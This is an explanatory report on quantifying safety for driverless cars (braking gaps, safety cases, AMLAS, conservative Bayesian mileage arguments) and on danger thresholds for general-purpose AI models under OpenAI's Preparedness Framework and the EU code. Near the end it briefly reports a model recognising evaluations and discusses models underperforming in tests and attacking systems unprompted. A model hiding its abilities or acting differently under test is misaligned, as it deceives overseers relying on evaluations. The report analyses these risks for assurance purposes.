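The smaller gap is dangerous if the driverless car can't brake as hard as assumed. Suppose the manufacturer assumed the car could brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s². If the car ahead makes an emergency stop, the driverless car hits it at 12.4 m/s, or 45 km/h.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that models such as RSS must include for a set of common traffic situations, including how fast those road users might be going and how hard they might brake. The manufacturer or regulator chooses the values, which depend on local roads and driving habits. In the example, raising the braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² would add 5 m to either gap. The 4 or 6 m/s² for the car behind is the manufacturer's promise about its own vehicle, which it can measure on a wet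 test track, whereas it can only observe how other people drive. Two manufacturers could follow IEEE 2846 with the same assumptions about everyone else and still keep gaps of 43 m and 24 m.

### How a safety case works

The manufacturer has to defend choices like these in its safety case. A safety case begins with a broad claim, for example that the car is free of unreasonable risk on the streets of one city. The manufacturer splits this into narrower claims about things such as steering, braking and detecting pedestrians, and keeps splitting until it can support each claim with evidence such as test results. It also has to argue that the evidence supports each narrow claim, and that the narrow claims together support the broad one.

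The argument usually needs the closest reading. Suppose the claim is that the car detects pedestrians well enough at night, and the evidence is that its detector found the pedestrian in 99.6% of 10,000 test images. The argument has to show that those images represent the nights on which the car will drive. If only 200 of the images show night scenes, all 40 misses could be among them. The detector might then miss a fifth of pedestrians at night even though the 99.6% figure is accurate.

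Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 for building this part of the case for a learned component. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Applied to a pedestrian detector, its six stages would look roughly like this:

1. Define the detector's job, the conditions it will work in, and what the rest of the car needs from it.
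2. Turn that into requirements that engineers can test on the model, for both accuracy and robustness to changes such as rain or darkness.
3. Collect data that meets written requirements. For example, the images must include children, wheelchair users and people with umbrellas, and the labels must be correct.
4. Train the model and record why the engineers chose this design.
5. Test it on data that the people who trained it have not seen.
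6. Put it in the car, check that it still works there, and plan for what happens when it fails or meets conditions outside its design.

Each stage produces its own claims, argument and evidence, which become part of the safety case for the whole car.

### From the whole car to a pedestrian detector

The EU regulation supplies a requirement to start from. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 km/h. (If something hides the pedestrian, the car has to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact.)

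At 60 km/h, with the braking and delays that the Commission assumes for cut-ins, the car needs 27 m to stop. If the engineers allow the detector half a second to recognise a pedestrian, the car travels another 8 m, so the detector has to start working when the pedestrian is 36 m away. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, and a pedestrian walks 3 m in that time. The detector therefore has to detect people who are still 3 m to the side of the point of impact, perhaps on the pavement.

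The next step is to decide how often the detector may fail. The following figures are invented, apart from the Commission's target of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. The manufacturer allots a tenth of that target, 10⁻⁸, to undetected pedestrians. A pedestrian walks into the car's path once every ten hours, and one in ten of those whom the car failed to detect would die. The detector may then miss at most

10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶

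or one pedestrian in a million.

The camera takes ten images a second, so the detector gets five images of each pedestrian in its half second. If the car brakes as soon as one image shows a pedestrian, it fails only when the detector misses all five. If misses are independent and happen at a rate *p* per image, *p*⁵ must be at most 10⁻⁶, so the detector could miss up to 6.3% of images. But the car would also brake for every false detection. A detector that sees a nonexistent pedestrian in one image in 10,000 would cause 3.6 needless emergency stops an hour, and other cars might run into the back of this one. If the car brakes only after three detections in five images, random false detections almost never cause a stop, but the detector can miss no more than about 0.46% of images.

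A detector normally gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the engineers choose the score at which a candidate counts as a detection. By this calculation, they should use the highest cut-off that misses no more than 0.46% of pedestrian images in the test set, which turns a requirement for the whole car into an action threshold for one learned component.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. A person in dark clothing at night looks much the same in all five images, so a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If the detector can't see one pedestrian in 1,000 for reasons like this, the car misses 1,000 times as many people as the target allows, however well it does on the others. If every miss carried over to all five images, the permitted miss rate per image would be one in a million instead of 0.46%. By the rule of three, 650 independent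 test images without a miss would support the 0.46% limit, but the one-in-a-million limit would need 3 million pedestrians without a miss.

A second sensor that doesn't depend on light, such as radar, could detect many of these people. If radar also misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the two sensors together miss one in a million only if their misses are unrelated, as with the two programs that screen impurities. Evidence that the misses are unrelated is often harder to get than evidence about either sensor alone.

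AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the learned component from the safety analysis of the whole car and does not supply the original target itself. A mistake in that analysis therefore carries over into the threshold. For example, if pedestrians walked into the car's path once an hour instead of once every ten hours, the limit would be one miss in 10 million.

The method also works best when the learned component has a well-defined job. Some newer "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from camera images to driving decisions, so they may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. Japan has raised the problem in the UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how these systems make decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.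 A manufacturer could still test whether the whole car stops for pedestrians, but each test would involve a drive or a simulation instead of an image. It could also add a separate detector as a safety filter and apply AMLAS to that.

### A case written to fit its conclusion

The manufacturer writes the safety case and wants to sell the car, so critics worry that it will assume the car is safe and look for evidence to support that. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

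There are more ways to make this kind of error with learned systems, because the manufacturer chooses the test images, the simulator scenarios and the human drivers used for comparison. The manufacturer can also narrow a claim to fit the evidence, for instance by excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain. This is legitimate if the car stops driving in heavy rain.

Supporters of safety cases reply that someone other than the manufacturer has to check them. In the EU, the approval authority or a technical service working for it reviews the case, makes spot checks and runs its own tests. Consumer Reports wants similar independent review in the United States, where NHTSA mostly intervenes after vehicles are on the road. It warns that without such review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Outside review helps only if the reviewers know enough to find the errors,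 and the manufacturer will nearly always know its own system better than they do.

Fixed tests are another protection, because a manufacturer can't dispute a crash on a test track. However, engineers can tune a car to pass a known test, and no list of tests covers everything that can happen on a road. The EU therefore uses both a list of scenarios, which includes the cut-in rule, and a safety case for everything else. The manufacturer may still depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. It also sets its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

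A more direct remedy is to require reviewers to look for reasons each claim might be false, and to require the manufacturer to answer them in the case. For the pedestrian detector, a reviewer might ask for the miss rate among people in dark clothing, which would expose the problem with assuming that misses are independent. The manufacturer could also commit to its acceptance criteria before it runs the tests, as the FDA requires in a change plan for a medical device. Neither measure would cost much compared with the testing.

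### Evidence after approval

Data from the road is the strongest check on a safety case because the manufacturer can't choose what the car encounters there. Consumer Reports points out that this data has to include the distance driven, since a count of crashes means little without it. The organisation also wants reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved.

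Fatal crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied more frequent events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Commission researchers tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using SHRP2, a collection of recordings of American drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on the area under the curve, and time to collision scored 0.832. A fleet could use such measurements to notice within weeks that its cars have begun to follow too closely. But these results come from human drivers, and a driverless car may crash for reasons unrelated to following distance, such as failing to recognise an overturned truck.

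When the evidence shows a problem, the manufacturer will want to retrain the model, and regulators will have to decide whether it is still the system they approved. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that WP.29's working party on automated vehicles believes a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the features covered by the original approval. Under that rule, a car could not keep changing its own driving software while in use, the way an insulin pump adjusts to its user. The Netherlands has since proposed an audited management system for AI, partly to avoid re-approving the model after every update. This would speed up improvements but return more of the decision to the manufacturer.

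The benchmark may also change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the 2026 regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029.

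## What miles without a fatal crash can prove

A driverless fleet can travel a long way without a fatal crash and still not be shown to be as safe as human drivers, because human drivers rarely have fatal crashes either. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, or one every 92 million miles. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that (cited in Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

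By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes many more miles. RAND estimated about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human one. A fleet with exactly that lower rate would have about 43 deaths over that distance.

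RAND's "95% confidence" means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatal crash. It doesn't mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safe. That probability also depends on how likely it seemed, before the driving began, that the fleet was safe, and RAND's method leaves out everything the manufacturer learned from design work, simulation and track tests.

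### Counting the evidence from before the road

Bayesian methods can include that earlier evidence, but they normally need a complete prior, which is a probability for every death rate the car might have. Nobody has the evidence to specify one. When the road record contains few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on which prior the analyst chose.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *e*. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the manufacturer's claim. Let *p* be the death rate the manufacturer wants to claim, here the human rate, and let *n* be the number of miles driven without a death.

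A sceptic who accepts θ but nothing else would reason as follows. If the car meets the goal, its rate is exactly *e*, the worst rate that still counts, because a clean record is then least expected from a good car. If it misses the goal, its rate is just above *p*. A lower rate would support the claim, and a higher one would make the clean record harder to explain. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − *e*)^*n* / [θ(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

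Imagine 1,000 car designs, of which 900 have a tenth of the human death rate and 100 have a rate slightly above the human one. Each design drives 76 million miles. About 828 of the safer designs and 44 of the others will finish without a death. If we know only that a design finished without a death, the chance that it is one of the safer ones is 828 out of 872, or 95%.

Setting the confidence to 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, and solving for the distance gives

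*n* ≈ [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (*p* − *e*)

| Starting confidence θ | Clean miles needed, goal a tenth of the human rate | Clean miles needed, goal a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 20 million | 18 million |
| 90% | 76 million | 69 million |
| 80% | 159 million | 144 million |
| 50% | 300 million | 273 million |
| 10% | 524 million | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues used the stricter goal and published the figures for starting confidences of 90% and 10%. The goal barely affects the number of miles needed here, but the starting confidence changes it more than twentyfold. With the goal at a tenth of the human rate, anyone whose starting confidence is below about 56% needs more miles than RAND asked for.

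Driving 76 million miles without a death is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. A car barely worse than a human driver would have a 44% chance of doing the same. The clean record only about doubles the odds that the car is good, from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1, so most of the confidence comes from what was assumed before the car reached the road.

A manufacturer also cannot use this method to support a rate below the goal, however many miles its cars drive without a fatal crash, because the assessor stated no confidence in rates that low. Supporting a rate just above the goal takes many miles. At a starting confidence of 90%, conservative inference needs more miles than RAND's method once the goal is more than three-quarters of the claimed rate.

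### What could justify 90%

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at earlier systems that passed similar checks and starting from the proportion that turned out to be as safe as intended. Simulated driving without failures can raise this figure. They place most hope in a separate safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and has a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, as they can the safety filters that check a robot arm's movements.

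The records of a few earlier systems are weak evidence about a new one. Suppose 18 of 20 comparable systems had met their goals. The observed share is 90%, but the true share could easily be as low as 72%, and at 72% the car needs 204 million miles without a fatal crash, compared with 76 million at 90%. There are not yet 20 comparable driverless systems with long records.

Whether the safety subsystem prevents a crash depends on which dangerous situations the learned driver gets the car into, and retraining changes those situations. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say that supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

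When the evidence doesn't determine a number, someone has to set it by judgment. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point to formal methods for getting probabilities from experts, such as asking how surprised they would be by various outcomes. American nuclear regulators have used such methods. Salako and Muhammad also recommend repeating the calculation with every reasonably defensible value. For a driverless car, that might mean reporting a range from 76 to 300 million miles. A regulator should be wary of a manufacturer that reports only the lower end, since the manufacturer gains from a high θ just as it does from an optimistic safety case.

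### Growing the fleet in stages

An operator can accumulate these miles in stages, starting with a few cars and using each safe stage to justify a larger one. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a 2022 proposal by Bishop and colleagues that bases the size of each stage on a conservative forecast of safe driving over a limited distance ahead.

The forecast needs a slightly different calculation because it concerns the next *m* miles rather than the underlying death rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the general version of this problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They stress that the method is conservative only about the claim it was set up for, so an assessor can't reuse the worst-case prior from one claim for another.

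For the forecast, the sceptic still puts the good car exactly at its goal. The bad car now gets whatever death rate makes trouble in the next stage most likely. If the rate were very high, the car would probably have killed someone already, and if it were very low, the next stage would probably be safe too. After 1 million clean miles, with another million planned, the worst rate is about one fatal crash every 1.4 million miles. With a starting confidence of 90%, the results are:

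| Size of the next stage | Highest chance that a bad car causes a fatal crash in it |
|---|---|
| Half the miles driven so far | 1.6% |
| Equal to the miles driven so far | 2.6% |
| Four times the miles driven so far | 5.5% |
| Nine times the miles driven so far | 7.1% |

A good car adds about 0.1 percentage points per million miles, because even a car with a tenth of the human rate will eventually kill someone. For the bad car, only the ratio between stages matters, so a fleet that doubles its total miles at each stage can go from 1 million to 128 million in seven steps without raising the figure above 2.6%.

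Human drivers have about a 1.1% chance of a death in a million miles, so by this estimate the second million is up to two and a half times as risky as human driving. Once a doubling stage is longer than about 3 million miles, even the sceptic's estimate of the risk is lower than the risk of human driving over the same distance. This holds only if the operator doesn't change the software and stops at the first fatal crash.

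This calculation can't justify the first stage of driving. Before the car has driven at all, the sceptic can assume that if the 10% doubt is correct, the car will crash at once. An operator has to justify those first miles in some other way, for instance by keeping a trained driver at the wheel.

### Launching before the proof is complete

Operators will launch with less evidence than any of these methods requires, so *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a rule for doing so responsibly. The usual criterion, positive risk balance, requires the car to be safer than a human driver, but nobody can be sure of that before launch. Positive trust balance instead requires the *expected* risk to be acceptable, and adds conditions to deal with the uncertainty in that estimate.

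The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. If a car has a 90% chance of being ten times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance of being five times more dangerous, its expected death rate is 59% of the human rate. The expectation is fine, but there is still one chance in ten of a disaster. Koopman and Wagner would allow a launch only with four things in place:

- as much analysis, simulation and road testing as is practicable
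- rigorous engineering, including the established safety standards for the car's conventional software
- a firm commitment to monitor the cars and fix problems after launch
- a strong and open safety culture at the company

They illustrate why testing isn't enough with an imaginary campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. Suppose there are 50 kinds of rare event that each occur once in 100 million miles. About 18 of them will be missing from the recordings, so the simulator won't contain them either. After launch, cars will encounter one of those 18 about once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of these encounters is fatal, they alone will cause a fatal crash every 54 million miles, which is a worse rate than that of human drivers.

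The monitoring therefore has to detect problems before anyone dies. Koopman and Wagner want companies to track near misses and other early signs, link each to a claim in the safety case, and investigate every one. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for each fatal crash. In a million miles, a car with a tenth of the human death rate would have about one near miss, and a car with five times the human rate would have about 55. The company could tell within months which kind of car it had. But the ratio is a guess, and a learned driver may fail without any near misses first.

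Positive trust balance sets no numbers, so two regulators could apply it to the same car and disagree. It also relies on the company's culture, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Koopman and Wagner do rule out the most obvious abuse, setting low standards at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. The rule also applies to pilot fleets, because the operator must expect the cars to be safe enough before launching even a few.

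### When the miles resemble each other

The calculations so far assume that every mile is an independent test. But a car that drives its first million miles in one quiet suburb has, in a sense, repeated the same test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine how much a small doubt about independence matters.

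The model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure follows another. If the chance that one failure follows another is 100%, every later test has the same result as the first. A system whose overall chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so tests after the first would add no information.

Salako and Zhao apply this to a nuclear shutdown system. The assessor puts a 5% probability on results that cluster in this way and another 5% on results that tend to alternate. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. The possibility of clustering causes the whole decline, and the possibility of alternation hardly matters.

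For the car with a 90% chance of meeting its goal, suppose that half of the remaining 10% goes to a clustering car just worse than human. The confidence becomes

0.9(1 − *e*)^*n* / [0.9(1 − *e*)^*n* + 0.05(1 − *p*)^*n* + 0.05]

The first term shrinks slowly, because even a good car would be expected to have a fatal crash eventually, but the last 0.05 never shrinks.

| Miles without a death | Confidence if every mile is independent | Confidence with a 5% chance of clustering |
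|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 95% | 92% |
| 200 million | 98% | 93% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 2 billion | over 99.9% | 67% |

With this much doubt, confidence never reaches 95%. With a 1% chance of clustering it does, after about 93 million miles.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which covers driverless cars, a few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the car isn't stuck repeating one result. A spotless record over billions of miles would suggest that the tests were too easy or that someone was failing to record crashes.

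Perfect clustering is an extreme assumption, and an assessor with good evidence against it can ignore the decline. That evidence has to come from the variety of the miles driven. By this arithmetic, an operator with 200 million miles and no fatal crash gains more from showing that those miles included enough night driving, rain and roadworks than from driving another 200 million.

### After one fatal crash

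A single fatal crash greatly increases the number of miles required. With a starting confidence of 90%, the car needed 76 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matched human drivers. If it has one fatal crash, the formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for that case requires about 1.56 billion miles in total.

Most of this increase comes from an extra assumption about the lowest death rate any car could have. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per million billion miles, to allow for tyres or engines that fail without warning. After a death, the sceptic can argue that a car that met its goal would have had this lowest rate. Such a car would almost certainly not have had a fatal crash, so this one probably missed the goal.

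Nobody has evidence that a car could be that safe. If the assessor sets the floor at a hundredth of the human death rate instead, the requirement after one death drops to about 500 million miles. A standard analysis that gives every death rate the same prior weight requires about 435 million miles. A regulator who uses the conservative method should fix the floor before the fleet launches, because after a crash the company will have a strong reason to argue for a high one.

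To support RAND's harder claim, a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles if 43 deaths occur over that distance. No fleet will drive that far in time for the evidence to be useful.

### New software and new cities

These totals assume that the car's software stays the same. The company will update it regularly, and will probably change it after a fatal crash. Miles driven with the old version are then weaker evidence of the new version's safety.

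How much more testing the new version needs depends on φ, the probability that it is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatal crash, enough for 95% confidence that it meets a goal of one hundredth of the human rate. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further testing. At 99%, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatal crash, and at 80%, about 170 million.

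The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed, even though the company now has more evidence. This is because the first version started with a 90% chance of meeting the goal, while the only claim about the second is that it is probably no worse than the first. If the company can make the full case for the new version from scratch, it would do better to start again at 69 million miles. Repeating the verification after an update can therefore help more than counting the old mileage.

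A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and updates its software every month would never reach even the 19 million miles on any one version. The company could argue that a separate, unchanged safety subsystem determines the death rate. That is plausible for small updates but much less so after a thorough retraining.

The same mathematics applies when a car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the new area is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of driving scenarios instead of 14%. The car has completed 200 scenarios there without a failure, which gives 84.4% confidence that it meets a fairly loose target of one failure per 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises that confidence to 89.9%, and adding more from there would barely help.

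### What a vague failure record hides

Conservative methods can still give overly optimistic answers if the failure records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad showed this in August 2026 for a learned safety monitor, a component that checks the car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. A coarse record shows only that it failed, not which of these happened.

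The monitor starts with a 90% chance of meeting its target of about one error in 9 billion decisions, and has to reach 95% confidence in a looser limit. The detailed and coarse records lead to the same answer until the monitor makes an error. If one error follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence using the detailed record, but only roughly 10 billion using the coarse one.

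If 1,000 cars ran non-stop and each made ten decisions a second, restoring the lost confidence would take under two weeks using the coarse record and 32 years using the detailed one.

The reason is similar to the one that made a fatal crash so damaging to the case for safety. If a sceptic knows that the monitor allowed a dangerous movement, they can argue that a good monitor's few errors would nearly all be needless interventions, so this error points strongly to a bad monitor. The sceptic can't argue this from the coarse record, because it doesn't show which type of error occurred. If the assessor uses the detailed record and sets no minimum rate for each type of error, they can't regain confidence in the monitor, however long it then runs without an error.

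These figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert decisions into miles or deaths. The size of the gap also depends on the minimum rates they chose, one in a million billion for each type of error. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Operators should record what kind of failure occurred, and an assessor who has only a total should calculate the confidence for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest.

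### What crash statistics can support

Companies have often pointed to how rarely a human has to take over from the car. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 such takeovers in 51 months of Waymo's public tests and estimated that the next would come after a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. An update could make the car far more dangerous, and the trend wouldn't show it until the next failure. A company can also improve its figure by discouraging its test drivers from taking over.

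Crashes are better evidence, and the less severe ones accumulate fastest. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, and its total has grown since. The table shows what 20 million and 200 million miles could reveal. The death rate comes from RAND, but the two injury rates are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Event | Assumed human rate | Expected in 20 million miles | Expected in 200 million miles | Clean miles needed to match humans |
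|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1 per million miles | 20 | 200 | 3 million |
| Crash with a serious injury | 1 per 10 million miles | 2 | 20 | 30 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 0.2 | 2.2 | 275 million |

If a fleet had 10 injury crashes in 20 million miles, where human drivers would have had 20, that record could support a claim about injury crashes, because a fleet no safer than humans would do that well only about 1% of the time. It would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have an 80% chance of covering the same distance without one. Even 200 million miles without a death would not rule out a death rate as high as 1.4 times the human rate.

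A low injury rate also does not establish a low death rate, because a learned driving system might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that distracted people cause and still fail to recognise a rare hazard at high speed.

The comparison with human drivers is usually the weakest part of a claim about injuries. People often don't report minor crashes, while a driverless fleet's sensors record them, which makes the fleet look worse. A fleet that stays on slow streets in good weather will look better than the national average for reasons unrelated to its software. If the right figure for human drivers on those streets was 14 injury crashes instead of 20, a fleet no better than human drivers would have 10 or fewer about 18% of the time, and the result would no longer support the claim. Koopman and Wagner list two of these threats, easy miles and software that changes during the test, and advise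 against using a general national death rate as the benchmark. They also ask whether the car shifts risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, which a total can hide.

When the operator supplies the crash data and mileage and chooses the comparison, outsiders can check its safety claim only if it publishes the mileage by place, road type and software version. Insurance claims and police reports provide a partly independent crash count, but neither includes the distance driven.

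The fleet also needs a rule for crashes that someone else caused. If a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless car and dies, the operator will want to leave the death out. But the human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one too. Under the conservative method with the lowest floor, counting that one death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to 1.56 billion.

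## Danger thresholds for general-purpose AI models

Regulators can compare a driverless car with human drivers, but they have no similar benchmark for the worst dangers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or it might attack a system by itself while doing another task. There is no long-standing standard for how capable a model may become in biology or hacking before it needs extra safeguards, and nobody wants to wait for a series of disasters to provide the data to set one. The companies that build the models have therefore written their own limits.

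### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. It is the second version of a policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023, and it covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and must not have been possible with the tools available in 2021.

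For each tracked area, OpenAI describes two levels of ability:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, towards making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
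| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and the company must also protect it from theft. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, because it can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

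Most of these thresholds contain no number. For instance, OpenAI does not say how much help counts as "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It points out that a model could make human hackers far more effective without automating an attack. It also finds the framework unclear about how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide.

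Comparing every model with the tools of 2021 does at least prevent the gradual drift that was possible with the insulin pump's revisions.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a given level. They give the model the best tools available and test a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

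The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides with oversight from a board committee. An indicative threshold resembles the alarm limit on a pump, but crossing it doesn't determine the recommendation, because the group also uses "holistic judgment". This lets the group discount a faulty test, but could also let it explain away an inconvenient result.

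Test scores are harder to trust when a model behaves differently under test. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, according to OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, as covered in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If a model underperforms in tests, OpenAI's policy is to find a better way to test it or use a conservative upper estimate of its ability. That estimate works as a margin, but the policy has no rule for how large the margin should be.

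### Borrowing a tolerable-risk figure

Engineers in older industries often decide how rarely a disaster should happen, then design to meet that target. The limits Zamalloa-Chion collected include targets of about 1 in 1.4 million a year for sudden, spreading structural failure in an ordinary American building and 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the core of an American nuclear reactor. He argues that many people accept probabilities of human extinction far above what these guidelines allow for individual deaths, and that AI developers should tolerate less risk than skyscraper designers do.

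A developer could, for example, start from HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at roughly that number of deaths.

The best argument for such a figure is that someone outside the company can set it before the model exists. A company can stretch "sufficiently minimize" to fit a product it wants to sell, but it can't stretch 1 in 100,000. A regulator could also hold every company to the same figure and make each one explain how it got from test results to a probability. A company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance of disaster even if it declines to name a figure.

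Critics object that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. By the rule of three, showing by counting that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 years without a disaster. An analyst would instead have to multiply estimates of how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help, and how often they would then succeed.

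Suppose the result is 1 in a million a year, but each of the four estimates could be ten times too high or too low. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 100, so the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million a year. The model could therefore be ten times over the limit or a thousand times under it. Attackers also change their methods in response to safeguards, which makes past data less useful.

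Zamalloa-Chion shares this worry. He doesn't want "clever arguments from AI labs" that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, or regulators asking for "fake low probabilities". He considers abundant caution more important than perfectly calibrated estimates.

Aircraft assessors also multiply uncertain numbers and compensate with deliberate pessimism, but they have measured failure rates for many components. AI developers have nothing comparable for the intentions of attackers. Even a poor estimate helps them compare safeguards, because a measure that halves the share of attackers who get through also halves the estimated risk, however uncertain the total is. A borrowed tolerable-risk figure therefore seems useful as a design target, but a company shouldn't be free to release a model just because its own estimate falls below that figure.

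Somebody would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them combined. If ten companies each just meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Borrowed figures can become outdated. Zamalloa-Chion notes that nuclear authorities still refer to risk limits based on American baselines from the 1980s.

### Risk tiers and margins in the EU code

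The European Union wants developers to use risk tiers and a safety margin, but leaves them to work out the values. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their legal safety duties under the EU's AI Act, though following the code is voluntary. The European Commission appointed the code's chairs as independent experts, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence norms outside Europe.

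The chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this meant models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations at the time, though the cut-off may change. Training compute is easy to measure before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Like the structural alert for an impurity, it determines which rules apply.

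According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, just before release developers must compare each systemic risk with tiers chosen beforehand, work out how much their safeguards reduce the risk, and quantify a safety margin. The margin must allow for gaps in earlier evaluations and for safeguards that may fail.

The margin could disappear quickly, because new models can be much more capable than the last, whereas an impurity's potency stays the same while toxicologists study it. On one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). At that pace, about 16 percentage points a month, a developer whose model was 20 points below a tier would reach it in five or six weeks.

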